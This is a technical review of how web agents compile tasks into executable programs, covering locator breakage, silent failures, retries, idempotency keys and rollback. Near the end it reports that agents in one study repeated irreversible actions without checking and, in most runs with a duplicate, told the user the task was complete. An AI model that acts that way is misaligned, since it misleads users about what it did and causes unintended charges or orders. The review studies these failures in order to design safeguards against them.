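The last number is the post's vote count. A program that takes the number from the line above would rank posts by their number of comments and raise no error. A type checker would miss the mistake because both the correct and incorrect programs convert text to a whole number. If the operation returned a record with the fields `votes` and `comments`, someone reading the program could see the mistake, but a type checker would still miss it because both fields would be whole numbers.

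ActionEngine failed on about 58 of its 655 tasks. Zhong and colleagues attribute about 23 of the failures to ambiguous requests and about 22 to searches whose results the model could not foresee. For example, a program searched GitLab for "OPT model" and found nothing, because the relevant issues had titles like "OPT-175B inference". None of the five checks would reject such a program. With a strong model and a well-tested map, most of the remaining mistakes seem to be ones that checks before execution can't detect. The weaker models in JIT-Planner still made many ordering mistakes, so the checks are more useful there.

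### What a proof of type safety covers

Liu (2026) gives a strict definition of type safety for agents in *λ_A*. λ_A is a small formal language based on the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of programs built from functions. It has constructs for calling a model, calling a tool, choosing between branches and repeating a step at most *n* times. Liu proves that a well-typed program either returns a value of its declared type or stops at a failed guard, which is a test written into the program, and that a loop with a limit of *n* ends after at most *n* rounds. The proof assistant Coq verified each step of the proofs for all 42 theorems.

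The result about loops, if applied to executable plans, would rule out the `while True` loop that counted comments in the Showerthoughts program. Only the version limited to 50 pages could be written in λ_A.

The proofs depend on assumptions that can easily fail on a website. Every tool must return a result for every input, which doesn't happen when a page fails to load. Every model call must also end. Liu sets the models' temperature to 0 and treats their answers as fixed.

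The types are also coarse. All text that goes into or comes out of a model has the type Str, so a price and a person's name are interchangeable. When a loop reaches its limit, Liu's formal rule returns the current value, so a program that stops after 50 pages and reports an incomplete count is type-safe. An introductory example instead treats reaching the limit as an error.

Liu built a linter, a tool that looks for likely mistakes in code, and ran it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. It classed 94.1% of them as structurally incomplete, for example because an agent had no way to end its loop. But when the linter read only the configuration files, 54% of its warnings were correct, because developers had often put the missing part in Python code elsewhere. When it read the Python code too, 96% to 100% of its warnings were correct on samples of 50 and 175 configurations. The 94.1% therefore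 reflects how developers spread an agent's logic over several files more than how many agents are faulty. An executable plan is easier to check for completeness because its whole control flow is in one program.

### Written procedures as programs

A policy check compares a program with a rule. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, instead turn the rule itself into a program. They use SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated bank or other organization and has to follow its standard operating procedures. Before the agent applies for a credit card on a customer's behalf, for instance, it must confirm that the username exists. Written as Python, the compiled procedure is roughly this:

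```
check = username_exists(username)
if not check.holds:
    refuse(check.evidence)
else:
    apply_credit_card(username, assets, income)
```

The compiler also adds steps that the rules imply. If a check requires the customer to be logged in, the compiler puts the login first, then adds anything the login requires, and so on until nothing is missing. It uses no model and compiles all 830 procedures in about a tenth of a second. However, it starts from machine-readable conditions that come with the benchmark, and the study doesn't test the harder step of getting such conditions from an ordinary manual.

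Yu and colleagues prove that the compiled program reaches the final action exactly when the procedure permits it. The proof assumes that whoever runs the program follows it and reports each check's result faithfully. In their system, a language model runs the program by reading the code, calling the tools and reporting the results. The software shows the model one function at a time and records any departure from the program, but doesn't prevent it, because customers change their minds and blocking an action could make recovery impossible.

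The results on 125 banking tasks show how much depends on the assumption. Four of the six models were:

| Model | Procedure as prose | Procedure as code | Code, one function at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

With the code shown one function at a time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also refused every request it should have refused. The figures exclude nine tasks that no earlier system had passed, in at least some cases because of faults in the simulator. If these tasks count as failures, the model's three scores are 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%.

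The proof applies equally to all of these models, but the two weakest did worse with the guided program than with the prose. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how well a model keeps track of its place in the procedure without being prompted to.

This is not an executable plan, because the model can still take any action. If ordinary software ran the same program, it would be guaranteed to follow the steps, and only the assumption that the results are faithful would remain. A database lookup can meet that assumption for a rule like "the username exists", but a rule like "the customer has given a good reason" would again need a model's judgement.

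### "Add 5" or "set to 5"

The WebArena task "5 blue Cronus yoga pants arrived, update the stock" allows two programs, here with made-up operation names:

```
set_stock(pants.id, read_stock(pants.id) + 5)

set_stock(pants.id, 5)
```

If the shop had 12 pairs, one program changes the stock to 17 and the other to 5. Both are correct Python and pass a whole number to `set_stock`. They use the same pages and meet the same preconditions. Both also comply with a policy against negative stock or unusually large changes. Zhong and colleagues regard the request as ambiguous, although a shop assistant would probably take "arrived" to mean that the 5 pairs are additional.

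A more exact postcondition, such as "new stock = old stock + 5", could let a checker reject the program that sets the stock to 5. But someone has to write that condition for this task. If the model writes it after misunderstanding the request, it will probably make the same mistake in both the condition and the program, and the program will pass the check. Separate operations such as `receive_stock(5)` and `correct_stock(5)` would make the choice easier for a reviewer to notice. Only the user can say which change was intended, and the program could ask with one question, "Should the stock be 17 or 5?"

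Every check that uses declarations assumes they are correct. Once Algorithm 1 handles branches and loops correctly, it can establish only that each operation's precondition will be met if the earlier operations have their declared effects. In JIT-Planner, a model writes both an operation's code and its conditions, and another prompt generates the description and schemas from that code. A misunderstanding of the website can therefore end up in all four.

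Even an operation that works as declared can do the wrong thing. `add_to_cart` searches for the menu item whose name is closest to the requested one. In Winston and colleagues' tasks, one café sells both a regular iced matcha latte and a ceremonial matcha latte. If the operation adds the wrong latte, the store page is still open afterwards, as `post` declares. The code reports success, and `post_check` checks only that report. The output can also include the name of the item added to the cart, which a program could compare with the requested name, but the checker doesn't require the model to write that comparison.

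## What happens when the website differs from what the program expects?

A check before execution compares the program with a description of the website, which may be out of date by the time the program runs. Suppose a program filters a shop's orders by the status "Successful", reads the table and gets an empty list. The developers may have renamed the table's class, so the locator finds nothing. The table may still have been loading. Or the shop may use the word "Complete" for these orders. All three causes produce the same empty list, but a renamed class requires a new locator, a slow table requires a longer wait, and an unexpected status requires a different search term.

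### Pages that change

Developers often change the details that locators rely on, such as an element's class or position, without changing what the page does. For *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) searched 359 open-source web application projects tested with Playwright or a similar library, Cypress. They found 9,572 edits to locators in 211 of these projects. For 580 edits in four projects, they restored the old locator and reran the test. The test failed in 449 cases (77%), while in the others the old locator still worked. One project accounts for more than half of the failures, and the failure rate across the other three is 62%.

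These developers knew about the changes because they had made them. Someone who automates another company's website usually finds out when a program fails.

Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, measured how long locators last on the homepages of 30 popular websites. They followed 933 elements through archived copies from September 2018 to September 2023, taken four months apart. From one copy to the next, 26% of XPath locators, which give a path to the element through the page's tree, stopped working. For 19% of the elements, both the XPath and the element's ID stopped working.

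If elements kept becoming unreachable at a rate of 19% every four months, about a quarter would be lost after five months and almost half after a year. Someone who gives the agent two tasks a week would need that full year to recover the cost of ActionEngine's crawl, and would probably have to repair much of the map before then.

The rate for an agent could be quite different. Homepages probably change more often than order tables or account settings, and archived copies don't always display correctly. On the other hand, Kluge and Stocco counted only elements that still existed in the later copy. Their estimate that a company could spend $8.6 million a year on repairs is much too high, because it applies the four-month rate to every weekly release. Zhong et al. and Winston et al. tested their systems only on copies of websites, so neither study shows how long a map or a set of cached tools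 lasts on a live site.

Companies also run A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page at the same time. A crawler records only one version, so a program based on its map may work for one user and fail for another.

A locator can also find the wrong element. In September 2022, this one found a button on Zoom's homepage for calling the company:

```
#black-topbar > div > ul > li:nth-child(2) > a
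```

One locator for a Zoom page selects the link in the second item of a list. By January 2023, Zoom had redesigned the page, and the same locator selected the "Support" button. A program that clicked it would have continued on the wrong page without an error.

Redesigns cause problems for step-by-step agents too. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The versions had the same content and tasks but were modelled on different eras of web design. Agents that used screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read text became brittle after training on a single version.

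Plans survived the redesigns much better. People refined a prose plan for each training task while looking at one version of the site, and a step-by-step agent then used the plans on all six versions. It completed 757 of 768 tasks, although it had also received the expected answers. A redesign seems to change the order of steps in a task less than the clicks needed to carry them out. This is a good reason to write programs with named operations, because the sketch can often stay the same after a redesign while someone repairs the locators in the map.

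### Pages that are not ready

After a click, a page often fetches new data in the background without reloading. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) identifies the unpredictable delay before the page updates as a source of flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code.

Playwright reduces the problem by waiting for a button to become clickable before it clicks. But reading the rows of a table returns whatever is there at that moment. If the program has just applied a filter, it may read the old, unfiltered rows and count them all. A fixed pause of two seconds would be too short on a bad day and a waste of time on most others, so it is better to wait for a sign that the update has finished:

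```
with page.expect_response("**/orders*"):
    page.locator("#apply").click()
page.locator(".loading").wait_for(state="hidden")
rows = page.locator("tr.order").all_inner_texts()
```

The first line makes the program wait for the server's reply, and the third makes it wait until the loading symbol has disappeared. Waiting only for the symbol to disappear would be risky, because Playwright also treats a symbol that hasn't appeared yet as hidden.

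Timing faults probably affect programs more than step-by-step agents. A model takes seconds to choose its next action, and by then the page has usually loaded.

Mismatches between the website and what the program expects are common. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) presents TESSARA, a system that writes Playwright scripts and repairs them as they run. Missing elements and timeouts caused 65% of its execution errors, though some of these may have come from wrong locators rather than slow pages. Menus that open on hover were particularly difficult. Hovering made up 8% of all actions but 15% of those after which TESSARA had to go back and try another way.

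### Search terms chosen too early

Most of ActionEngine's failures with the refined map came about equally from ambiguous requests and searches. For example, when asked to "thumbs down the top 2 posts ever in history", ActionEngine chose the top posts of the whole site instead of those in the forum called "history". None of the failures came from a broken locator. This shows that the locators were correct, but WebArena's websites never change, so it doesn't show whether the locators would keep working after a website changed.

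The search for open issues about the "OPT model" found nothing because the issue titles used names such as "OPT-175B" and "Open Pre-trained Transformer". A person or a step-by-step agent could see the empty result, shorten the search to "OPT" and try again.

A program can try several terms if the model thinks of them in advance:

```
found = {}
for term in ["OPT", "Open Pre-trained Transformer"]:
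    for issue in search_issues(term):
        found[issue.id] = issue
```

This would probably have worked, since a model that knows what OPT stands for could have supplied both terms. If the project has only a few hundred open issues, the program could also read all the titles instead of searching, and have a quarantined model pick the relevant ones. Neither method works if the site uses a term that nobody could have guessed and has too much content to read in full.

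Another failed task was to find the cheapest "switch card holder" for at least 15 cards. The shop's search returned phone wallets along with holders for Nintendo Switch game cards. Zhong and colleagues write that the planner cannot filter out such results without seeing them. But a quarantined call could filter them during the run, as in ActionEngine's program for the shoe storage task. Some of the search failures therefore seem to come more from weaknesses in the programs the model wrote than from the limits of writing programs in advance.

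Search functions also differ from site to site. In TimeWarp, the encyclopedia requires a close match with the title, while the news site ranks articles by how often the search words occur. Ishmam and Marino think an agent is unlikely to search successfully there without backtracking. Testing a site's search during the crawl and describing how it works would help, but the description can't list the words that people use in their posts.

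### Loud and silent failures

If a click times out, Playwright raises an exception and ActionEngine can tell which node of the program caused it. This is a loud failure. The search for "OPT model" fails silently:

```
issues = search_issues("OPT model")
return f"{len(issues)} open issues about the OPT model"
```

The program reports zero issues, and the user has no reason to doubt it.

An assertion can make such a failure loud. It states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. For the shop's orders, the program could contain three of them:

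```
filter_orders(status="Successful")
rows = read_orders()

assert len(rows) == read_record_count()
assert all(r.status == "Successful" for r in rows)
assert rows, "No orders with this status"
```

| Assertion | Fault that triggers it |
| --- | --- |
| The number of rows equals the record count that the page displays | The locator for the rows no longer works |
| Every row has the requested status | The program read the table before the filter took effect |
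| There is at least one row | The shop uses a different word for the status |

This version works only if the table fits on one page. The last assertion also stops the program when the shop has no such orders and the right answer is zero. A false alarm leads to an extra model call or a question to the user, which is usually better than a wrong answer that nobody notices.

Dhulipala and colleagues provide a rough measure of how common silent failures are. They recorded how many of TESSARA's scripts ran to the end and how many also reached a page that fitted the task:

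| Benchmark | Ran to the end | Also met the goal | Missed the goal, as a share of scripts that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager (public websites) | 78.2% | 59.3% | 24% |
| VisualWebArena (copies of websites) | 66.5% | 54.8% | 18% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 59.8% | 51.9% | 13% |

SeeAct is an older agent that works step by step. When its actions were converted into scripts, about half of the scripts that ran did not achieve the goal. Both systems used GPT-4V, which is now an old model, and their scripts consisted of clicks and keystrokes. Programs made of tested operations would probably do better, but running to the end would still be weak evidence that a program had achieved its goal.

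TESSARA uses a model to judge whether the final page fits the task. On 150 cases that people had also checked, the model agreed with them 90% of the time. However, its precision was only 81%, so almost one in five of the scripts it approved had failed. An assertion that compares two numbers doesn't have this problem, but someone has to know which numbers to compare.

### How ActionEngine repairs a program

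When a node fails, ActionEngine calls its repair component, the Patcher, which is a step-by-step agent that can use the browser and edit the map. The Patcher receives a record of the addresses the program visited and the actions that succeeded or failed. What it does next depends on the fault:

| Fault | Repair | Kept for later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python code fails, for example on invalid JSON | Edit the faulty block of code | No |
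| A click times out because of an old locator | Find the element on the current page | Yes, as a new locator in the map |
| An operation's description is wrong | Correct the map | Yes |
| The plan doesn't fit the task | Rewrite part of the program or all of it | No |

The program then continues from the repaired part, so the earlier steps don't have to run again. (If the failed step had already changed something on the website, repeating it could cause damage.)

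The main test ran without the Patcher, so it doesn't show how often repairs fix a failing program. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the Patcher could also refine search terms after seeing the results. However, the runtime calls the Patcher only after a failure, and an empty list of issues doesn't raise an exception. For the "OPT model" task, the program would need an assertion like the one above to trigger the Patcher.

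In the practice tasks before the test, correcting the map raised the success rate in the store's administration panel (Shopping Admin) from 74.0% to 95.3%, or by about 39 of the 182 tasks. The Patcher replaced locators, added waits and extended the descriptions of operations. Its new locators describe an element by its role and label, for example a button named "Save".

Refinement also merged some redundant operations that had confused the planner, which left the map with four fewer operations. The study doesn't break down the gain by type of repair. On GitLab, where refinement helped most, the map grew by 66 operations.

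The website had not changed since the crawl, so these repairs corrected the crawler's mistakes. The same methods should help after a redesign, but nobody has yet tested ActionEngine on a redesigned site. A locator based on role and label would still work if the layout changed, but it would fail if the shop renamed "Save" to "Apply".

### Finding an element again

Finding a moved element doesn't always require a language model. Kluge and Stocco tested an existing algorithm called Similo, which stores the properties of an element while its locator still works. When the locator fails, Similo compares the stored element T with every candidate C on the new page:

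score(T, C) = Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ(T, C)

Here sᵢ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar the two elements are in property *i*, such as their text, tag or position, and wᵢ is the weight of that property. The original version gives visible text a weight of 1.5 and position 0.5. The method selects the candidate with the highest score.

Similo found 95.8% of the elements whose ID and XPath had both stopped working. Kluge and Stocco raised this to 98.8% by tuning the weights on these homepages, so the tuned version may do somewhat worse on other pages. On older test data, with one to five years between the copies of each page, the original version found only about 80%. It is therefore worth updating the stored properties often.

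Similo always returns an element, even if the right one is gone. On Zoom's new homepage, the "Join" button had a different tag, and Similo chose "Sign Up Free" instead. Such a mistake might be tolerable in a program that only reads text, but a program about to click a purchase button should stop if the best match has a low score. The library that Kluge and Stocco built for Selenium can issue a warning when the score is low.

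### Removing a tool or going back a step

If a tool's precondition or postcondition fails during a run, JIT-Planner's runtime marks the tool as invalid and has the model write a new plan without it, rather than repairing the tool. The new plan may have to use generic actions such as clicking and typing, which are slower. Winston and colleagues also mention giving tools an expiry date or retesting them regularly, but they didn't test any of these methods on a website that had changed.

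How well invalidation works depends on the postconditions. Suppose a redesign breaks the locator inside `list_menu_items`, and the tool returns an empty menu. The tool still passes its check and remains in use, because the postcondition requires only that the browser be on the store's page. A slow page load can also make a working tool fail its check, so trying the tool again later would be better than removing it after one failure.

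TESSARA links each step of its prose plan to the code for that step. When a step's code fails, a model looks at the current page and writes new code from that step on, keeping the earlier code. If several attempts fail, the system goes back a step, for instance by closing a dialog or clearing a field, and plans again from there. When a version of the system instead had to rewrite the whole script after a failure, the share of scripts that met the goal fell from 77% to 65% on shopping tasks and from 70% to 52% on GitLab.

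Going back worked in about three quarters of 1,118 attempts. It succeeded 88% of the time after the script had followed a link or opened a menu, but only 41% after it had submitted a form. TESSARA is designed to treat submitted forms as irreversible, and Dhulipala and colleagues don't explain why it tried to go back after submissions.

After each step, TESSARA checks only whether the code ran. The model evaluates the page only at the end, so TESSARA would not detect a mistaken click on Zoom's "Support" button until a later step failed or the script finished.

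### Bot detection, CAPTCHAs and rate limits

Live websites may also block a program that works perfectly. Many try to detect automated visitors, show them a CAPTCHA or limit requests per minute. WebArena and REAL have no CAPTCHAs or bot detection, so their success rates don't account for such blocking. Dhulipala and colleagues, who used public websites for one of their benchmarks, list CAPTCHAs as a limitation of their system.

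Speed may make the problem worse, because a website could easily misclassify JIT-Planner's rapid clicks as an attack or scraping. If the website then refuses its requests, Winston and colleagues expect false alarms in their postcondition checks. The system would then fall back on generic tools and lose much of its speed, even though nothing was wrong with the cached tools.

A repair component could do more harm. If a CAPTCHA appears where a list of products should be, the component might replace a correct locator in the map with one that fits the CAPTCHA page. The runtime should check for signs that the site has refused access before it treats the failure as a fault in the program. For a rate limit, the server often sends error code 429 and may include a wait time, which the program can follow. At a CAPTCHA, the program should stop and hand the browser to the user.

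### When step-by-step action is the better choice

Piet and colleagues want compiled programs to be the default, but they name three situations that may still require a step-by-step agent. The task may be open-ended exploration, such as finding out what a small company's website offers. The instructions may appear only during the run, as when a user asks the agent to follow a software project's setup guide. Or the website may have no trustworthy interface.

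A step-by-step agent is also cheaper for a single task on an unfamiliar site, because a crawl recovers its cost only after dozens of tasks. The agent is cheaper as well if the site changes so often that the map needs expensive repairs every few weeks.

For tasks that depend on search, a few extra lines of code may be enough if the program can read everything relevant or the likely search terms are easy to guess. If each result suggests the next search, the model has to see the results. It can search using read-only operations, then pass the items it found to a fixed program that makes any changes. This weakens security because text on the pages can again influence the model's next action, but during the search the worst available action would be to read the wrong page.

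## What damage can a mistaken program do on a live website?

A program that only reads a website can waste time or return a wrong answer, but one that places orders, sends messages or deletes records has side effects, so a mistake can cost money or destroy data even if nobody is attacking the user.

### A wrong filter inside a loop

Suppose the owner of an online store wants to remove some test accounts, all of which have email addresses ending in "@test.example". The program filters the customer table and deletes every row it reads:

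```
filter_customers(email="@test.example")
for customer in read_customers():
    delete_customer(customer.id)
```

If the filter has no effect and the table holds 200 customers, the program deletes all 200. According to Winston and colleagues, a cached operation takes roughly half a second to two seconds, so the whole loop would take between two and seven minutes. The owner would have to notice the mistake within that time to save any of the accounts.

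A step-by-step agent could make the same mistake, but a 50-step limit like the one in the WebArena-Pro test would stop it after at most 50 single deletions. This protection is weak because many admin panels have a "select all" box that lets an agent delete everything in a few clicks.

The program can check what it has read before it deletes anything:

```
targets = read_customers()
assert all(c.email.endswith("@test.example") for c in targets)
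assert len(targets) <= 20
```

The first assertion catches a filter that had no effect. The second also helps if the model misunderstood the rule. If it had searched for "test" anywhere in the address, for example, the list would include a customer at "contest@winery.example". The limit of 20 has to come from the owner, who probably knows there are about a dozen test accounts.

### Stopping between two linked actions

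Some tasks consist of two changes that are only useful together. To move a medical appointment, a program might do this:

```
cancel_appointment(old.id)
book_appointment(new_slot)
```

A program that reschedules a patient's appointment might cancel the old one before booking the new one. If the login expires between the two steps, the patient has no appointment. If the program books first, the same failure leaves the patient with two appointments, which is easier to fix. Some booking systems don't allow a second appointment, though. In that case, the program should at least confirm that the new slot is free before it cancels the old one, although another patient could still take the slot in between.

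Rerunning the program from the start can add to the damage. One of Winston and colleagues' tasks was to forward the first two emails in an inbox and then delete the originals. If a program forwards both, deletes one and stops, the "first two" emails are now the remaining original and one that the user never mentioned. A second run would forward and delete both. To resume safely, the program has to save the emails' IDs and record each action it completes.

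A single operation can also stop halfway. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* with a fault that creates an invoice record but leaves required fields empty. A check that only confirms the record exists would pass, so their check also compares the invoice number and the amount.

### The right action on the wrong account

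Many people have a personal and a business account with the same shop, and the browser stays logged in to whichever they used last. If a program orders office chairs for the business while the personal account is logged in, every operation works and every postcondition holds, but the shop charges the wrong account.

The same can happen with records. If an employee asks the agent to close Anna Schmidt's account and the search finds two customers with that name, `search_customers("Anna Schmidt")[0]` simply takes the first. Two assertions would prevent both mistakes:

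```
assert current_user() == "office@firm.example"
matches = search_customers("Anna Schmidt")
assert len(matches) == 1, "Ask which customer is meant"
```

Without them, the run ends normally, and the mistake may only come to light when the other Anna Schmidt tries to log in.

### Retrying an order

Suppose a program clicks "Place order" and the confirmation page doesn't load in time. The request may never have reached the shop, or the shop may have accepted the order and its reply got lost. The program gets the same timeout in both cases.

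Suppose a company's program submits 1,000 orders and 20 time out, although 10 of those 20 went through. If the program repeats all 20, it creates 10 duplicates, and if it repeats none, 10 orders are missing.

With a status check, the program reads the list of orders before trying again. If the list is up to date, the program finds the 10 completed orders and repeats only the other 10. But if three of the completed orders take a few minutes to appear in the list, the program repeats those as well.

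An idempotency key is a unique code that the program sends with an order. If the shop receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first instead of creating another order. The program can then repeat all 20 requests without checking anything.

| What the program does after a timeout | Duplicate orders | Missing orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the order | 10 | 0 |
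| Gives up | 0 | 10 |
| Checks an up-to-date list, then repeats if necessary | 0 | 0 |
| Checks a list that lacks three orders, then repeats if necessary | 3 | 0 |
| Repeats the order with the same key | 0 | 0 |

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the order list after a timeout cannot always ensure that an order is placed exactly once. The order may be missing from the list because the request was lost or because it is still on its way, and the program cannot tell which until the request arrives. A program that always completes the task when the request is lost must repeat the order at some point. If the original request was only delayed and arrives after that point, the customer gets two orders. Only a known maximum delay would help, because the program could wait that long before checking.

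Li also tested nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, with tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first, so they repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way. Both figures come only from runs with these faults, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

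The models worked step by step, but in one condition, software between the model and the services automatically repeated failed requests up to three times, as a program with a standard retry function would. Because of these retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A poor status check can be worse than none. The strong models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could check, trusting a list that didn't yet show the action. They duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, for which they usually asked a simulated human operator who knew what had happened. If an order is missing from a list that the site updates slowly, an executable plan should likewise ask the user.

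Keys worked much better. When Li let every action that needed one accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates from late requests occurred because the model had sent the first request without a key. In two cases it made up a new key for the second attempt, and both led to duplicates. A program can avoid this mistake by creating the key before the loop:

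```
key = new_key()
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        order = place_order(cart, idempotency_key=key)
        break
    except Timeout:
        pass
else:
    report("Please check whether the order went through")
```

If the first line were inside the loop, each attempt would have its own key, and the shop would treat each one as a new order. The same problem arises if the program fails and the fallback writes a new program, so the runtime has to save the key along with the other values.

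Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's name, the action, its inputs and the current time period. If the program recomputes the key for a retry after a new period has started, the key will be different. If a customer orders two identical gift cards within one period, both orders get the same key and the shop ignores the second. Using a random key for each intended order avoids both problems.

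However, a program that clicks through a website usually can't add a key, because the page's code writes the request. Keys help mainly with operations that call an API, and only if the API supports them. In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven actions that needed a key accepted one, and Li thinks many real APIs offer even fewer.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared blind retries with a combination of status checks and keys. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates was 72% with blind retries and 20% with the combination on one task, and 76% and 20% on the other. They tested one small model, with 25 runs per condition. Because they prompted the model to retry blindly in the comparison group, the study shows the harm of that instruction but doesn't show how models behave without it.

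### Safe and idempotent requests

HTTP, the standard for communication between browsers and websites, gives each request a method and describes which methods are harmless to repeat. According to *Safe (HTTP Methods)* in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, a safe method is meant only to read data, not to change anything on the server. MDN's *Idempotent* defines an idempotent method as one whose intended effect is the same whether the server receives the request once or several times.

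| Request | Safe | Idempotent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `GET /orders` (read the orders) | Yes | Yes |
| `PUT /profile/address` (replace the address) | No | Yes |
| `DELETE /emails/812` (delete email 812) | No | Yes |
| `POST /orders` (create an order) | No | Not guaranteed |

ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* summarises the standard's rule that software should not automatically retry a request that isn't idempotent unless repeating it is known to be harmless or the first request is known not to have taken effect.

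An idempotent request can still do harm. A `DELETE` request for the wrong email destroys it on the first attempt, and idempotence only ensures that repeating the request does no additional damage.

A program that clicks can't easily apply these rules, because a button doesn't show which request it will send. An "Apply" button may filter a table with `GET` on one page and save new prices with `POST` on another. Repeating a click can also do more than repeating the request behind it. `DELETE /emails/812` always refers to the same email, but clicking "delete" on whichever email is first in the list removes a different one each time.

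A crawler could record each operation's HTTP method in the map, so that the runtime could check which operations it may repeat. The method is only a rough guide, though, because many sites use `POST` for complicated searches that change nothing. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard, proposes a separate method for such searches so that software can repeat them automatically. Relying on the method is more dangerous when a badly built site deletes something in response to a `GET` request, which the HTTP standard defines as safe.

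### Running several copies to save time

Winston and colleagues' second component, JIT-Scheduler, can run up to four copies of a task at once and keep the result of the first to finish. This technique, which they call hedging, saves time when one step is sometimes slow, because at least one copy will probably get through it quickly.

Hedging was the fastest strategy on average for nine of the 27 tasks. Eight of those nine change something: five make purchases, such as "Buy a taco from any store and make sure you place the order", and three delete emails. In a worked example, JIT-Scheduler chose hedging for ordering a sandwich because the estimated time was 115 seconds instead of 134.

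If the system runs four copies of a program at once on a real delivery site, the customer could receive four sandwiches. The system stops the slower copies once the first has finished, but they may have already placed their own orders. In another task, which is to buy five espresso machines, four copies could buy 20. When the task is to forward and delete the first two emails, a slower copy may forward and delete the next two because the first two are already gone.

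The tests almost certainly couldn't reveal this problem. They ran on REAL's simulated sites, which store each visitor's orders and emails in that visitor's browser. Winston and colleagues gave every copy a separate browser session, so each had its own shop and inbox. On a live site, all four sessions would use the same account. The paper describes stopping the slower copies but not what happens to changes they have already made.

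JIT-Planner doesn't have this problem, because it runs only one of the programs it writes.

Piet and colleagues also suggest running several candidate programs, for instance with different search terms, and choosing the best result. They restrict this to idempotent tasks, which excludes ordering a sandwich, but the restriction isn't quite strict enough because the candidates differ. If one candidate deletes issue 12 and another deletes issue 21, each can repeat its request harmlessly, yet together they delete an issue that the user wanted to keep. Candidates are safe to run together only if they all only read data. A system could use several candidates to find the sandwich and then let a single program place the order. That program should also be the one that adds the sandwich to the shopping cart, since all candidates on a live site would share the cart.

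### What benchmarks measure

A success rate doesn't show how much damage an agent does when it fails. REAL requires the changes on the site to match the expected ones exactly, so a duplicate order counts as a failure. But it gives the same score to an agent that does nothing and one that deletes the whole inbox. In the study by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, the agent with status checks completed every run of one task at the highest fault level but repeated an action in 20% of them, so the success score evidently didn't count repetitions as failures.

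The web-agent safety benchmarks reviewed in *SecureWebArena* (2025) cover harmful user requests, prompt injection, cultural sensitivity and company policies, but not accidental damage. Li's benchmark tracks duplicates and changes to the wrong records, but its agents call simulated tools instead of using web pages. *WAREX* adds network and server errors to existing web benchmarks. According to Li, neither it nor similar tests track whether a failed action took effect anyway.

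None of these studies measures how often executable plans cause accidental damage on live websites.

### Dry runs and confirmations

In a dry run, the program reads the live website, but the runtime lists each change instead of making it. In the test-account example, the owner would see "would delete 200 customers" and could stop there. The tests that Piet and colleagues propose use simulated responses, so they can find errors in the code but not a filter that fails on the real site.

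*ClawBench* (2026) shows that a similar approach works on live websites. It lets agents carry out everyday tasks but blocks the final request that would place the order or submit the form. People had to identify this request for every task, and the benchmark leaves out tasks for which blocking a single request is not enough. According to its documentation, browsing up to that point can still have side effects, such as marking an email as read when the agent opens it.

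A dry run can't get past a step whose result the program needs. If a site shows delivery options only after saving an address, the program has to save the address to see them. The program can still do as much reading and calculating as possible first, then make its changes together at the end. This makes the changes easier for the user to review and leaves less time in which a failure could leave the task half done.

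A confirmation belongs directly before the first irreversible action, and it should show the actual values:

```
total = read_total()
confirm(f"Order 2 headphones for {total} to {address}?")
assert read_total() == total
place_order()
```

The assertion matters because the price may change while the user is deciding. For the test accounts, one question listing all the names would be better than 200 separate questions. Piet and colleagues warn that people who have to review many actions get used to approving them.

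Models don't seem to take extra care with irreversible actions on their own. After an unclear error, the agents in Li's study repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rarely warned the user, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported that they had completed the task. An executable plan can require confirmation in its code, so that step doesn't depend on the model's caution during the run.

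### Undoing an action

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Several recent papers apply this idea to agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction and requires the system to reverse or compensate for the task's intermediate effects if it fails.

A website rarely lets a visitor reverse several actions together, so a program has to undo them with compensating actions, such as cancelling an order it has placed. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, writes a compensating action for each step before the run and carries out these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, which a separate agent uses to undo them.

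The result is often not the same as if nothing had happened:

| Action | Compensating action | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place an order | Cancel it | A fee, or a parcel that has already left |
| Charge a card | Refund it | A few days without the money |
| Publish a post | Delete it | Readers who saw it |
| Delete a customer | Create the account again | A missing order history |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The original email |

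Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. A compensating action such as a refund can also fail, or it can time out and leave the agent unsure whether to retry it.

*Cordon* (2026) delays effects on outside systems until it has checked the whole transaction. It guarantees a true rollback only for data the system controls, such as local files. Once an email has been sent, Cordon can only record or compensate for it.

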